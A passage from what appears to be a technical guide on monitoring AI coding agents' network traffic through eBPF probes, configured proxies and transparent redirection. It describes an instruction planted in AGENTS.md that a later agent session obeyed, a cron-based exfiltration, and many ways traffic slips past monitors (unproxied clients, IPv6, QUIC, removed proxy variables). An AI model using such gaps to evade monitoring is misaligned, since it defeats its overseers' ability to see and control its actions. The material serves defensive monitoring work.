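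Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the cron attack, it recorded 165 log entries across five model interactions and traced the final network connection back to the interaction that produced the script. In the second case, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. A later session read the file and ran the command while answering an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

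Labels can spread too far. If a labelled process writes to a shared cache, every program that opens the cache may receive the label, including programs that the agent never influenced. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording the old one as a related link. It also does not replace a newer label with an older one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing, so it is unclear how many false links an investigator would have to discard.

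AgentLoupe's overhead was measured over five runs per task, and AgentSight was tested on the same machine. The table compares these results with the original measurements of AgentSight, which used similar but not identical tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, test by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without label spreading | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
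| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading the labels. Small differences in the table mean little, because an agent may make a different number of model calls each time it attempts a task. AgentSight's average overhead is 2.9% in both tests, but its slowest task was writing code in one and understanding a repository in the other.

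### An empty log from a working agent

These tools can interpret a model call only if the probe captures it, and that depends on how the developers built the agent program. Older versions of Claude Code, for example, ran on Node.js with a shared OpenSSL library, and AgentSight's standard probe worked without adjustment. Anthropic then switched to a single 213 MB executable based on Bun, a different JavaScript runtime. This executable contains its own statically linked copy of BoringSSL, Google's variant of OpenSSL, and omits the symbols that would identify the library's functions.

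The standard probe relied on a shared library that Claude Code no longer used, and eunomia reports that the probe captured nothing in a ten-second run. When the developers pointed it at the executable instead, it stopped with an error because it couldn't find a function named SSL_write. The error was more useful than the empty log, because an idle agent would have produced the same log.

Even after the developers had located the functions, they missed the model calls for two other reasons. First, they had set the probe to record only threads named "claude", but Claude Code sends its traffic from a thread named "HTTP Client". The filter used a kernel function that returns the name of the thread, not of the process. Second, when they ran the probe without the filter for 60 seconds, the agent had already sent its request and made no new one during the capture. The probe recorded status checks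 and usage reports but no model calls, so the developers suspected that Claude Code had a second encryption path and investigated at length. A later capture, started in time, contained 12 model calls.

A defender can avoid the last two problems by selecting processes by process ID instead of name and starting the monitor before the agent. The build problem requires a continuing check against the system-call log, since any update may change the encryption library. For example, if the log shows that process 4210 sent 41,026 bytes to port 443 but the probe has no text from that process, the monitor has missed something and should raise an alert. Sending a known test request after each update would also reveal whether the probe has stopped capturing text.

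According to its current documentation, AgentSight now automatically finds statically linked libraries in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and programs that run on Node.js. Its probes still can't be used for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because Cursor mostly runs on macOS or Windows, its encryption code is in a helper process and an executable without symbols, and its messages use a binary format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor itself writes, so the defender has to trust that those files are accurate.

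### Go, Rust and Java

The package manager and other commands may not use the agent's encryption library, so a probe that works for the agent program may miss their traffic.

Go programs normally use Go's own TLS code, which the compiler copies into every executable, so a monitor has to attach probes to each program separately, and the functions are in a different place each time. Speedscale's *Under the Hood with Go TLS and eBPF* describes two further complications. Go passes arguments in different processor registers from those that probes for C programs expect, and the convention has changed between versions of the language. Go also moves a thread's stack when it needs more space, which makes ordinary return probes unreliable because they place a return address on the stack. Speedscale instead sets a normal probe at every instruction where the read function can return.

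Many Rust programs use a library called rustls, which encrypts and decrypts text but leaves the sending and receiving to the program. *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026) explains why this breaks the usual way of matching incoming text to a connection. For outgoing data, the system call still follows the encryption, so the usual method works. For incoming data, the system call that identifies the connection finishes before rustls decrypts the text. Sivko's probe therefore records the last connection from which each thread received data.

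Rust also caused a less obvious error. Sivko's first version recorded reads as returning only one byte or none, because the probe read the register that indicates success or failure instead of the one that held the size. A probe can fire and still record the wrong data, so a defender testing one should check the captured text against a known message.

Java is the hardest of the three. Its standard TLS code is written in Java and runs inside the Java virtual machine, so there is no native function for a probe to watch. Sivko (2026), in *Making encrypted Java traffic observable with eBPF*, solves this by injecting a small agent (an add-on to the virtual machine, unrelated to AI) into the running program. The add-on copies the first 1 KB of each message and passes it to an empty native function, which the probe can watch. This is enough to recognise a database query but would miss nearly all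 of a 40 KiB model call.

The injection also changes the monitored program, and avoiding such changes is one of the main attractions of library probes. In a test with 1,000 requests per second, the injection raised the program's processor use by 15%. It doesn't support the interface that many asynchronous Java programs use for TLS, and it skips Java programs that GraalVM has compiled to native executables. OpenTelemetry's tool also injects an add-on for Java's TLS and only partly supports GraalVM executables, according to Observability Summit North America's *eBPF Auto-Instrumentation in OBI* (2026).

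### Recovering the keys instead

A monitor can avoid searching for library functions by taking the session keys from the program's memory. *X-Ray-TLS* (Moriconi, Levillain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that briefly stops the program near the start and end of the TLS handshake and copies its writable memory both times. The keys should be among the data that changed in between. The tool tries likely candidates until it finds the keys that decrypt the recorded traffic.

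This method worked with six TLS libraries without being adjusted for each one. It also decrypted every TLS connection from a container that installed Python packages and built a software image, a task similar to the package installation (B). It works whatever the names or positions of the library's functions, as long as the keys are in the program's memory.

The method has other weaknesses. Copying memory froze a test program for up to 900 milliseconds in the slowest mode, and a very short-lived process may exit before the tool can copy anything. The tool can't decrypt resumed TLS 1.3 sessions, in which the client and server use a secret from an earlier connection. It also fails if the program leaves encryption to the kernel, because the keys are then outside the program's memory. Like library probes, it requires root privileges. Because it decrypts recorded traffic, it is better suited to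 investigating past requests than to deciding whether to let a request through.

### Memory that the program controls

A library probe copies whatever the program's memory contains when a thread reaches the breakpoint. This is enough to monitor an honest agent that follows a planted instruction, if the probe supports the agent's build.

Hostile code can avoid the monitored library, or it can change the text in the short time between the probe copying it and the library encrypting it. A similar race affects file paths in system calls, where the fix is to make the kernel use its own copy. That fix doesn't work here because the library encrypts the text in the program's memory, not the kernel's copy.

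Gopalakrishna considers this weakness inherent in any probe that reads text before encryption from memory an adversary controls. Gopalakrishna's system blocks encrypted traffic when the probe supplies no text for it, but an adversary could still pass a harmless decoy through the monitored function and send the real data by another route. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends library probes when an honest agent may receive hostile input, and kernel control of connections when the code itself may be hostile. In the bug-fix example, a defender could rely on the probe to read the agent's model calls, but should restrict where the newly installed package can connect, whatever text the probe captures.

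## Proxies that the client must choose to use

A configured proxy gives a defender one place to record connections and refuse unwanted ones, whichever encryption library each program contains. It needs no breakpoints in the agent's code, so an update that moves the library's functions doesn't affect it. However, a program uses the proxy only if its code reads the proxy setting. Some agents and agent tools didn't read it, and they either failed or connected without the proxy.

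### Where programs look for a proxy

macOS and Windows have system-wide proxy settings, which browsers and many desktop applications follow. Servers and command-line programs often ignore them. Backstage, a portal for software developers, has a backend that runs on Node.js, and its documentation warns that the browser's and operating system's proxy settings don't help there. On Windows, settings made with the netsh command reach only programs that use the WinHTTP interface, according to GitHub's *Configuring a proxy for Linux and Windows runners*, so other programs still need environment variables.

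The system setting can also point to a proxy auto-configuration (PAC) file, which contains a JavaScript function that takes the URL of a connection and returns the proxy to use. Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome* gives the example return values `PROXY foo:2138`, `SOCKS5 foo:1080` (SOCKS is another proxy protocol) and `DIRECT`, which means no proxy. The function can also return a list, such as a proxy followed by `DIRECT`, and the client then connects directly if the proxy doesn't respond. A defender who wants a complete log should leave `DIRECT` out of such lists. Programs that can't run JavaScript can't use the file. curl's *PAC* advises users of curl, a common command-line download tool, to read the file themselves and work out which proxy to enter.

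Most command-line programs rely instead on environment variables, which are named text values that a process normally copies to any process it starts. Setting HTTPS_PROXY to `http://127.0.0.1:8080` directs requests for https:// addresses to a proxy on the same machine. The value begins with http:// because the client's first message to the proxy is unencrypted, even though the later request to the server is encrypted. HTTP_PROXY does the same for http:// addresses, ALL_PROXY covers both, and NO_PROXY lists hosts that clients should contact directly.

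No formal standard defines the proxy environment variables, so programs differ in which one they use when several are set. In curl, a variable for a specific protocol overrides ALL_PROXY and, according to curl's manual, the lower-case version of a variable overrides the upper-case one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the first one it finds in the order https_proxy, HTTPS_PROXY, http_proxy, HTTP_PROXY.

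curl accepts the http_proxy environment variable only in lower case because of an old security problem. curl's *Proxy environment variables* describes how some web servers run scripts and copy each request header into a variable whose name starts with HTTP_. A stranger could therefore set HTTP_PROXY for the script by sending a header called "Proxy". If a defender sets only the upper-case version, curl's unencrypted requests will not go through the proxy on most systems.

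Finally, developers can choose a proxy in code, which may override all other proxy settings. In Node.js, they can replace the global object that opens connections for the older http and https functions, but this doesn't affect the newer fetch function. One program may therefore send some requests through the proxy and the rest directly. Node's fetch library also has a component that reads the proxy variables, but according to Node.js, creating it changes nothing until the developer registers it.

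### The CONNECT exchange

When a client has found its proxy, it uses an HTTP method called CONNECT to request a tunnel to the server. For the model call (A), the exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent opens an ordinary connection to the proxy.
2. It sends a short unencrypted request, `CONNECT api.provider.example:443`.
3. The proxy checks the host and port against its rules. If they are acceptable, it looks up the address and opens a connection to the provider.
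4. The proxy answers with status 200 and from then on copies bytes in both directions.
5. The agent carries out its TLS handshake with the provider through this tunnel, checks the provider's real certificate and sends the encrypted request.

If the proxy forbids the host, it refuses at the third step, before the agent has sent any of its 40 KiB. A configured proxy is therefore a reasonable place to enforce a list of permitted hosts, even if it never decrypts anything.

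The log below shows what such a proxy could record for actions A to C. The model call has the same byte counts as in the system-call log, and the other figures are invented.

| Action | Host and port | Duration | Bytes sent | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call (A) | api.provider.example:443 | 6 s | 41,543 | 5,280 |
| Package installation (B) | registry.example:443 | 2 s | 2,900 | 1,840,000 |
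| File upload (C) | files.example:443 | 1 s | 20,700 | 4,600 |

The host name is the main gain over the system-call log, which contains only an IP address. The client has to tell the proxy where to connect, so the proxy usually receives the name even if the client encrypts the SNI. A client may give an IP address instead, but the defender can configure the proxy to refuse such requests.

Still, the name identifies only the server that the proxy contacted. If the company and a stranger both have accounts with the same file host, an upload to either account produces the same entry. The proxy also can't read the path, the headers or the file. (For an unencrypted http:// address, the client sends the proxy the whole request, so the proxy can read everything.)

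Attributing traffic to a process is harder than with the kernel's records, because the proxy receives a connection from a port rather than from a named process. A proxy on the same machine can look up which process owns that port, but only while the connection is open, and a remote proxy can't look it up. A defender can make the log easier to interpret by assigning a separate proxy port or separate proxy credentials to each agent run. Separate ports are the safer choice, because some clients don't accept credentials in the proxy's address.

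### What each language reads by default

The package manager in (B) and the upload program in (C) may come from any developer and be written in any language. The table shows how common HTTP clients behave under their default proxy settings.

| Client | Proxy settings it reads by default | Exceptions | Do child processes inherit the settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | http_proxy (lower case only), HTTPS_PROXY, ALL_PROXY | NO_PROXY; a name covers its subdomains; address ranges such as 192.168.0.0/16 work since version 7.86.0 | Yes |
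| Python requests | The proxy variables; if there are none, the system settings on macOS and Windows | NO_PROXY; a name covers its subdomains | Variables only |
| Python httpx | The same as requests | NO_PROXY; a name covers its subdomains | Variables only |
| Node.js | None, unless someone sets NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1 or starts it with --use-env-proxy | NO_PROXY; a name covers only itself, and `.company.com` covers subdomains | Variables yes, command-line option generally no |
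| Go | HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, in either case | NO_PROXY; a name covers its subdomains; address ranges work; the machine's own address is always an exception | Yes |
| Java | Java properties such as https.proxyHost, not the variables | The property http.nonProxyHosts | No |
| Rust reqwest | The proxy variables, and the system settings on macOS and Windows | NO_PROXY; a name covers its subdomains; address ranges work | Variables only |

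Node.js matters most here because many agents and MCP tools run on it. Its opt-in for proxy environment variables works for the http and https functions from versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0, and for fetch from versions 22.21.0 and 24.0.0. Developers can also turn it on inside a program with a function added in versions 24.14.0 and 25.4.0, according to Node.js' *http.setGlobalProxyFromEnv*. A defender who can't change the program can set NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY alongside the usual proxy variables, though this doesn't help if the program overrides the default connection settings.

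Go and Rust programs usually use the proxy variables without further configuration. *httpproxy* (2026), the documentation for a copy of Go's proxy package, describes how the package reads them. Willison (2025), in *GitHub CLI API Proxy Investigation*, found that GitHub's command-line tool, which is written in Go, uses them without further configuration. RAPS CLI's *Proxy Support* documents the same behavior for a tool that uses the Rust library reqwest. A developer in either language can still build a client that ignores the variables.

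The exceptions in NO_PROXY affect coverage as much as the proxy address does. Suppose a company sets NO_PROXY to `example.com` to exempt one internal site. A Node.js program still uses the proxy for api.example.com, but a Go program connects to that host directly, so the proxy's log misses anything the Go program uploads there. curl and Go treat `10.0.0.0/8` as a range of addresses, but Claude Code doesn't support ranges in this form. GitLab (2021) notes that even in programs that do, a range matches only if the request uses an IP address rather than a name.

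GitLab learned about these differences from a customer whose proxy settings let git push work from the command line while changes made in the web interface failed. GitLab's services are written in Ruby and Go, which interpret the variables differently. A defender should therefore keep the list of exceptions short, write out full host names and test the list with each language in use.

A child process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, but the parent can pass on fewer. Helpers that were already running don't receive the agent's proxy variables, and neither do jobs that the system scheduler starts later. In Bao and colleagues' cron attack, for example, the script would probably have started without them. Docker may also require its own proxy configuration, according to GitHub's documentation.

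### Three parts of one application

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, combines many of these mechanisms. Anthropic documents its behaviour for companies that reach the model through their own gateway or a cloud provider. The application window follows the operating system's settings and consults any PAC file for each request. The agent, Claude Code, doesn't read those settings. When a session starts, the application looks up the proxy for the model's address and passes that one proxy to the agent through HTTPS_PROXY and HTTP_PROXY. Commands that the agent runs in the isolated shell of a Cowork session (a mode for general office tasks) follow the system settings on macOS and Windows, but on Linux they receive no proxy settings.

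Companies' PAC files often send traffic directly to internal hosts. If the model gateway is internal, the PAC file returns `DIRECT` for its address, and an agent that uses one proxy for all its traffic usually receives no proxy. Its web fetches and connections to remote MCP servers then also go directly, even to hosts for which the PAC file specifies a proxy. Anthropic's remedy is to set the agent's proxy variables separately, with an exception for the gateway.

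Administrators can instead pin a proxy, which makes the application ignore the operating system's settings. What happens in a failure depends on which kind of setting they pin:

- If they pin a fixed proxy and it becomes unreachable, requests fail. The application doesn't try a direct connection, so it fails closed.
- If they pin a PAC file and the application can't download it, the application connects directly and the agent gets no proxy, so both fail open.

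The isolated shell downloads its own copy of the PAC file when it starts. If that download fails, the shell can fail open while the rest of the application still uses the proxy. With a pinned file, it doesn't retry until its next start. A sign-in page that arrives in place of the file also counts as a failed download, and a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi could easily receive one. The application records this failure in a log on the machine, but a defender who collects only the proxy's log will miss it, so it is worth collecting both logs or pinning a fixed proxy.

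Pinning a proxy requires Claude Desktop 1.44121.1 or later. Earlier releases ignore the setting and use the operating system's proxy settings, so an administrator who pins a proxy across a company should first check that no older versions are still installed.

### Agents that missed the proxy

Users of Cursor's command-line agent were affected by the Node.js default. In *Cursor agent (CLI) behind corporate proxy?*, a user of the version from 4 September 2025 wrote that the Cursor editor worked behind the company proxy but the command-line agent didn't, even with the proxy variables set. *Cursor CLI Agent Fails Behind Corporate Proxy on RHEL* describes the same problem in the version from 9 January 2026. The agent reported an invalid API key, although the key worked on another machine. The user tried 18 steps before concluding that the agent's copy of Node.js never contacted the proxy. Cursor's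 staff called this a known issue and gave no date for a fix.

That version of the agent contained Node.js 24.5.0, which can read the variables after the opt-in. The opt-in might have been enough, but the user's list of attempts doesn't include it.

The Cursor editor later had proxy problems too. In *Cursor started ignoring Http 1.1 Proxy settings*, a user reported that version 3.9.16, built in June 2026, bypassed the proxy and connected straight to the internet. Cursor's staff thought the error message meant that the editor had found the proxy's address but failed to connect to it. Another user gave clearer evidence that version 3.10.20, built in July, ignored the environment variables, the system settings and the editor's own proxy setting, all of which pointed to a local proxy. Version 3.7.42 had worked. Staff advised staying on 3.7 and turning off automatic updates, and again gave no date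 for a fix.

An automatic update can therefore stop a proxy from logging an agent's traffic, even if the company hasn't changed any settings. Going back to the old version may not fix this. The user found that after installing 3.10, a copy of 3.7 installed alongside it had the same fault, and staff suspected that the two versions shared stored settings. The company can use the test request that checks a library probe after each update to check that the proxy still logs the agent's traffic.

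The command-line MCP client mcpc used Node's fetch, which ignored the proxy environment variables, so it couldn't reach any server from inside Claude Code's sandbox, where all traffic has to go through a local proxy. The project closed one proposed fix, *Add proxy support for HTTPS_PROXY/https_proxy environment variables*. It added support on 1 March 2026, in version 0.1.10, with the change *Added support for HTTPS_PROXY / HTTP_PROXY / NO_PROXY env vars* (Curn, 2026).

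A program that supports proxies may still not support the type it is given. In *MCP connections fail when system proxy is SOCKS via PAC on macOS*, a Cursor user reports that connections to MCP servers failed when the PAC file named a SOCKS proxy. Staff thought that MCP traffic probably used different networking code from the rest of the editor, and suggested adding `DIRECT` after the SOCKS proxy as a workaround. That would restore the connection in some cases, but the proxy would not log it.

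People noticed most of these faults because something stopped working. The command-line agent and mcpc were on networks where the proxy was the only way out, so their direct connections failed. On an open network, those connections would have succeeded, and users would have had no reason to complain.

### Tests that fail because of the proxy

Proxy variables can also affect programs that should ignore them. This is especially troublesome for coding agents because they run so many tests. GitHub's Agentic Workflows firewall, which restricts the network access of agents in GitHub's automation service, sets the variables so that programs in the agent's container use Squid, a widely used proxy. The firewall also redirects connections to Squid at the kernel level. Mossaka's *HTTP_PROXY/HTTPS_PROXY environment variables leak into test suites causing false failures* reports that when the firewall's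 developers ran the tests of several open-source projects in March 2026, the variables caused 28 failures in the requests library and 24 in httpx, along with certificate errors in a Node.js library and minor problems in two Go projects. All of these tests passed on GitHub's ordinary machines.

Some tests check certificates and received Squid's instead of the one they expected. Others deliberately contact a nonexistent server, or one on the same machine, and received an error from the proxy instead of the expected result. GitHub's project labelled the report "invalid", so it hasn't accepted this as a fault in the firewall, but the effect is well established. *Autopkgtest fails when HTTP proxy is used* reports that Ubuntu's developers found several of the requests library's own tests failed whenever the proxy variables were set, and released a fix.

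Mossaka's preferred solution was to remove the variables just before the agent's command runs and rely on the kernel's redirection. HTTPS connections would then presumably fail unless Squid also had a port for redirected connections. Yarn 4 and Corepack, two Node.js package tools, had already failed this way because they read only lower-case versions of the variables, which were not set. They tried to connect directly, and the firewall redirected them to a Squid port that expected a CONNECT request. Mossaka (2026) had added the lower-case versions earlier the same month to fix this.

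An agent that sees 28 false test failures may start to "repair" correct code, or it may work out the cause and remove the proxy variables itself. Another of Mossaka's options was to instruct agents to remove them. On an open network, every later request from that shell would then bypass the proxy, although the agent had done nothing malicious. A defender can avoid some of these problems by listing the machine's own addresses in NO_PROXY and by running tests without the variables in an environment with no outside access.

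### Entries that never appear

Suppose the package installed in (B) contains a Node.js script that uses fetch to send a file to an outside server. The proxy's log contains only the model call and the download from the registry, just as it would if the script had sent nothing. A client that ignores the proxy setting produces no error or suspicious entry, so a gap in the log may mean that the agent was idle or that its traffic took another route.

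Programs that bypass the proxy are a worse problem than programs that library probes miss. A probe usually misses a program because of how the program was built, and the defender can find that out in advance by testing it. But a program can stop using the proxy while it runs, because any process can change its own environment variables or ignore them when it opens a connection.

Anthropic's documentation says that "a proxy setting is routing, not enforcement." The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send its traffic through a filtering proxy, similarly describes proxy routing as a guardrail within the process, not as an operating-system-level sandbox.

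Blocking every other route to the internet prevents clients from bypassing the proxy. A firewall rule on the agent's machine can let only the proxy's user account connect to the internet and restrict all other accounts to the proxy's port. A company can also enforce this on its network, so that only the proxy can reach outside addresses. AgentBouncer's restriction on connect calls has the same effect. If the firewall logs the connections it refuses, the log will include attempts to bypass the proxy.

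Several details determine whether the rule is complete:

- It should cover IPv6 as well as IPv4, and UDP as well as TCP, because the newest version of HTTP runs over UDP.
- It should restrict name lookups to a resolver that the defender controls, because a lookup can itself carry a small amount of data.
- Each host in NO_PROXY needs its own permission in the firewall, and the firewall should log connections to it, since the proxy won't.
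- The agent must not be able to change the rule, stop the proxy or run programs under the proxy's account.

The defender should then test the rule by attempting a direct connection. *Fix proxy integration tests* shows GitHub's developers doing this in the tests for their cache tool. They block direct traffic, confirm that a direct request fails, and only then test whether the tool works through the proxy. Without that check, a tool that ignored the proxy would pass the test by connecting directly.

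A defender who can't block direct connections on a machine can still detect them by comparing the system-call log with the proxy's log. Any successful connection to an outside address by a process other than the proxy will be missing from the proxy's log. This is weaker than blocking, because data may have already left the machine by the time the defender finds the connection.

Blocking also breaks any program that doesn't read the variables, including Java tools and Node.js programs without the opt-in, until someone configures it individually. Mossaka describes how GitHub's firewall does this for Maven, Gradle and sbt, three build tools that run on Java, by copying the proxy's host and port from HTTP_PROXY into each tool's settings. A defender who doesn't know in advance which tools an agent will install can't prepare all of them this way.

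## Transparent proxies: redirecting traffic without the client's cooperation

Even a program that ignores its proxy setting must connect through the kernel, so the operating system can redirect its connections to a transparent proxy. If an installed package contains a Node.js script that uploads a file with fetch, the upload appears in the proxy's log. Traffic from Java build tools also reaches the proxy without individual configuration. However, the proxy still receives ciphertext, and the client no longer sends it a request specifying which server to connect to.

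### From the provider's address to a local port

mitmproxy, an open-source proxy for inspecting traffic, has a transparent mode, and its documentation describes the sequence. For the model call (A) on Linux, it goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up the provider's name and calls connect with the address 203.0.113.10 and port 443.
2. A packet-filter rule in the kernel changes the destination to port 8080 on the same machine, where the proxy is listening. The kernel keeps a record of the original destination.
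3. The proxy accepts the connection and asks the kernel for that record.
4. The agent sends its ClientHello as if to the provider, and the proxy reads the server name in the SNI field.
5. The proxy opens its own connection to the provider. It then either copies the encrypted bytes in both directions or terminates TLS.

If the proxy only copies the bytes, it can log the original address and port, the SNI, the times and the byte counts, but it cannot read the 40 KiB request. The system-call log also contains the provider's address, because the agent asked to connect to it, so a defender can match the two logs by address and time.

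Redirection covers more programs than a configured proxy but identifies their destinations less reliably. A configured proxy usually receives the host name in the CONNECT request. A transparent proxy reliably receives the IP address, but it receives the name only if the client sends a readable SNI. The proxy also needs a port set up for redirected connections. Yarn and Corepack broke behind GitHub's firewall because the port there wasn't.

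### Redirection on Linux

The sequence above uses address rewriting, which is named REDIRECT in packet-filter rules. mitmproxy's *Transparent Proxying* gives rules that redirect TCP connections to ports 80 and 443 from every user account except the proxy's own. Without that exception, the kernel would send the proxy's outgoing connections back to the proxy in an endless loop. Once the rules are active, network calls fail until mitmproxy starts, so this arrangement fails closed if the proxy stops.

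According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Transparent proxy support*, when the kernel rewrites a packet's destination, a UDP proxy can't find out where the packet was going, and even for TCP, recovering the address involves a race condition. The alternative, TPROXY, delivers the packet to the proxy without changing its destination. A socket option lets the proxy accept traffic for addresses that don't belong to the machine. According to PowerDNS's draft guide, *Linux transparent proxy support*, the proxy can then read the original address from the accepted TCP connection or request it with each UDP packet. According to the same guide, TPROXY works only on packets that enter the machine from outside. It therefore suits an agent in a virtual machine or container whose traffic the host forwards, while rewriting is simpler for an agent that runs directly on the host.

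A third method attaches an eBPF program to a control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. A new process normally joins its parent's group, so the program also covers the shell and package manager in (B). eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* describes a hook that runs whenever a process in the group calls connect, and can block the call or replace the destination address. The hook works on the kernel's copy of the address, so another thread can't change it after the check.

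iximiuz Labs' *Transparent Egress Proxy with eBPF and Envoy* builds a working example with Envoy, a widely used proxy. Three eBPF programs cooperate. The first saves the original destination under an identifier for the client's socket, then replaces it with Envoy's address. The second records which local port that socket uses. When Envoy asks the kernel for the original destination, the third looks up the client's port, finds the saved address and returns it. To prevent a loop, Envoy puts a numeric mark on its own connections, and the first program ignores any connection with that mark. A process with permission to set the mark would escape redirection too, so a defender should withhold that permission from the agent, or keep the proxy outside the group and use no mark.

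The defender can instead put the agent's processes in a network namespace, which has its own network interfaces, routes and firewall rules, and give that namespace a single exit. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a production system in which each agent run has its own virtual network. The firewall permits traffic only to the proxy's address and port, and logs and drops everything else. The proxy variables are still set, but only to help programs find the proxy. A program that ignores them fails to connect, unless the defender adds a rule at the exit that redirects its traffic. The system also needed a separate rule for connections to the host machine itself, because those don't pass through the rules for forwarded traffic.

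mitmproxy's developers considered several of these methods for local capture, a mode that intercepts chosen programs on the same machine. As Hils, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Intercepting Linux Applications*, explain, packet-filter rules can't select a process by name, and namespaces were hard to make convenient for users. They wrote an eBPF program that runs whenever a process creates a socket. If the process is on the list, the program assigns the socket to a virtual network device, from which mitmproxy reads the packets and reassembles them into streams.

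### Redirection on macOS and Windows

macOS lets an approved system extension decide what happens to each flow, which is either a TCP connection or a series of UDP datagrams between the same two endpoints. Apple's *Handling Flow Copying* explains that a transparent proxy extension can choose by application or destination. If it accepts a flow, it opens the connection to the server itself and copies the data. If it declines, the operating system sends the flow out directly, whereas with Apple's other types of proxy extension the system discards it. An error in the selection rules of a transparent proxy extension can therefore let traffic bypass the proxy unnoticed.

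mitmproxy first tried an extension that handles raw packets, but it made selecting individual applications difficult. Micheletti and Hils (2023), in *Intercepting macOS Applications*, report switching to one that handles flows. mitmproxy's documentation also gives packet-filter rules for macOS, but an Apple developer forum post, *Network Extension vs ad hoc techniques on macOS*, refers readers to a note titled "Packet Filter is not API". A company that depends on those rules should expect that a system update could break them.

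On Windows, a driver can redirect connections through the Windows Filtering Platform. Microsoft's *Using Bind or Connect Redirection* describes how the driver saves the original destination in a buffer and replaces it with the proxy's address. The proxy retrieves the buffer when it accepts the connection, and attaches a record to its own outgoing connection so that Windows can relate the two connections. To prevent a loop, the driver checks whether a connection has already been redirected. *Intercepting Windows Applications* (Hils, 2024) explains that mitmproxy instead captures individual packets and reassembles the streams itself.

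| Method | What it can select by | How the proxy learns the destination | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux address rewriting | Port, network interface or user account | Asks the kernel for its record | Loses the destination of UDP packets |
| Linux TPROXY | Port or network interface | Reads it from the connection or packet | Doesn't act on the machine's own traffic |
| Linux control-group hook | Process group | Another hook returns the saved address | Needs separate hooks for IPv4, IPv6 and UDP |
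| Linux namespace with one exit | Everything in the namespace | From the client's CONNECT request, or from an added redirection rule | Programs that ignore the proxy fail unless a rule redirects them |
| macOS system extension | Application or destination | The system supplies it with the flow | Declined flows go out directly |
| Windows connection redirection | Conditions set in the driver | Requests the driver's saved buffer | Drops some UDP traffic |

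### Connections outside the rule

A redirection rule covers only the connections it matches, and a defender can easily choose the wrong criterion. In local capture mode, mitmproxy can select traffic by process name or process ID. A rule for the agent's ID would capture the model call (A) but not the package manager's connections (B), which come from another process. Process names are also unreliable. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* notes that on Linux the tool compares only the first 16 characters of a name, and a name filter made eunomia's probe miss Claude Code's traffic.

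Matching traffic by user account or process group covers child processes better, but each method misses connections the other can catch. In Bao and colleagues' cron attack, the script runs outside the agent's process group, so a group hook would miss its connection. An account rule would catch it if the script ran under the agent's account. If the agent started a helper that ran under another account, a group hook would catch the helper's traffic but an account rule would miss it. A defender can give the agent its own account, redirect that account's traffic, and block direct connections from every account except the proxy's.

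IPv6 is easy to miss because Linux usually needs separate rules for it. mitmproxy lists each packet-filter rule twice, once for IPv4 and once for IPv6, and eBPF has separate connect hooks for the two protocols. The iximiuz Labs example redirects only IPv4, so a client that prefers IPv6 would bypass Envoy. simedw disables IPv6 in the sandbox. A rule that covers only ports 80 and 443 also misses traffic to an HTTPS service on port 8443. Redirecting all TCP ports, or blocking those that aren't redirected, closes this gap.

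Name lookups are harder to restrict with a transparent proxy than with a configured one. A client using a configured proxy sends it a host name and the proxy looks up the address, which let simedw remove name lookups from the sandbox completely. A client behind a transparent proxy has to look up the address itself before it can connect, so the defender has to provide a resolver, log its queries and block all other resolvers. The log can also supply a name for a connection that has no readable SNI.

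Other machines need their own redirection rules. mitmproxy's local capture doesn't work in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and it captures a container's traffic only if the container shares the host's network. A defender can instead redirect traffic where the virtual machine or container connects to the host. For a tool server on a remote machine, the local proxy can log the agent's connection to the server, but logging the server's own connections requires a monitor on that machine. Redirection rules can't capture the file deletion (D), which uses standard input and output, or the web search (E), which the provider runs.

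Some of these gaps appear only when something fails. For example, an eBPF hook may detach when the program that loaded it exits, and connections then bypass the proxy. A defender should try connecting directly over both IPv4 and IPv6, from the agent and from a child process, while the proxy is running and again after stopping it.

### Why operators block HTTP/3

HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, an encrypted transport protocol that uses UDP, so a rule that redirects TCP port 443 misses it. An agent's first request to a site might use TCP and appear in the log. If the site's reply advertises HTTP/3, the agent might switch to it, and its later requests would be missing from the log.

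mitmproxy announced full HTTP/3 support with version 11, and its local capture mode handles UDP. Getting the packets to a proxy is often harder than supporting the protocol. Address rewriting on Linux loses their original destination, so the defender needs TPROXY or another method. On Windows, a local process can send UDP through a "connected" socket, which has a fixed destination. If a driver redirects that traffic to a local proxy, Windows drops the packets, according to Microsoft's *Failed to redirect connected UDP traffic to a local proxy service*. Microsoft's workaround requires the sending program to use a different function, which a defender can't arrange for software that someone else wrote.

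Operators often block UDP port 443 instead. Most clients that support HTTP/3 also support older versions over TCP, so when QUIC fails they connect over TCP and the existing rule redirects the traffic. Rejecting the packets explicitly is usually better than silently dropping them, because the client may otherwise wait for a timeout. Without QUIC, connections lose some speed, and services that work only over QUIC become unavailable. Blocking only port 443 leaves other UDP ports open. simedw drops all UDP, which is practical there because the sandbox doesn't need name lookups.

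### Filtering by server name

A transparent proxy can enforce a list of permitted hosts without decrypting anything. It reads the SNI from the ClientHello, compares the name with the list, and either closes the connection or forwards the bytes. The client's encrypted connection still ends at the real server, so the client doesn't need to trust a new CA.

The client chooses the name in the SNI, however, and that name may not match the address the client is connecting to. The proxy can reduce this risk by looking up the name itself and connecting to the resulting address instead of the original one. It should also refuse private addresses, because a permitted name might resolve to a machine inside the company. When many sites share an address, the encrypted request may still be for a different site from the one in the SNI, and only a proxy that decrypts the request can check this.

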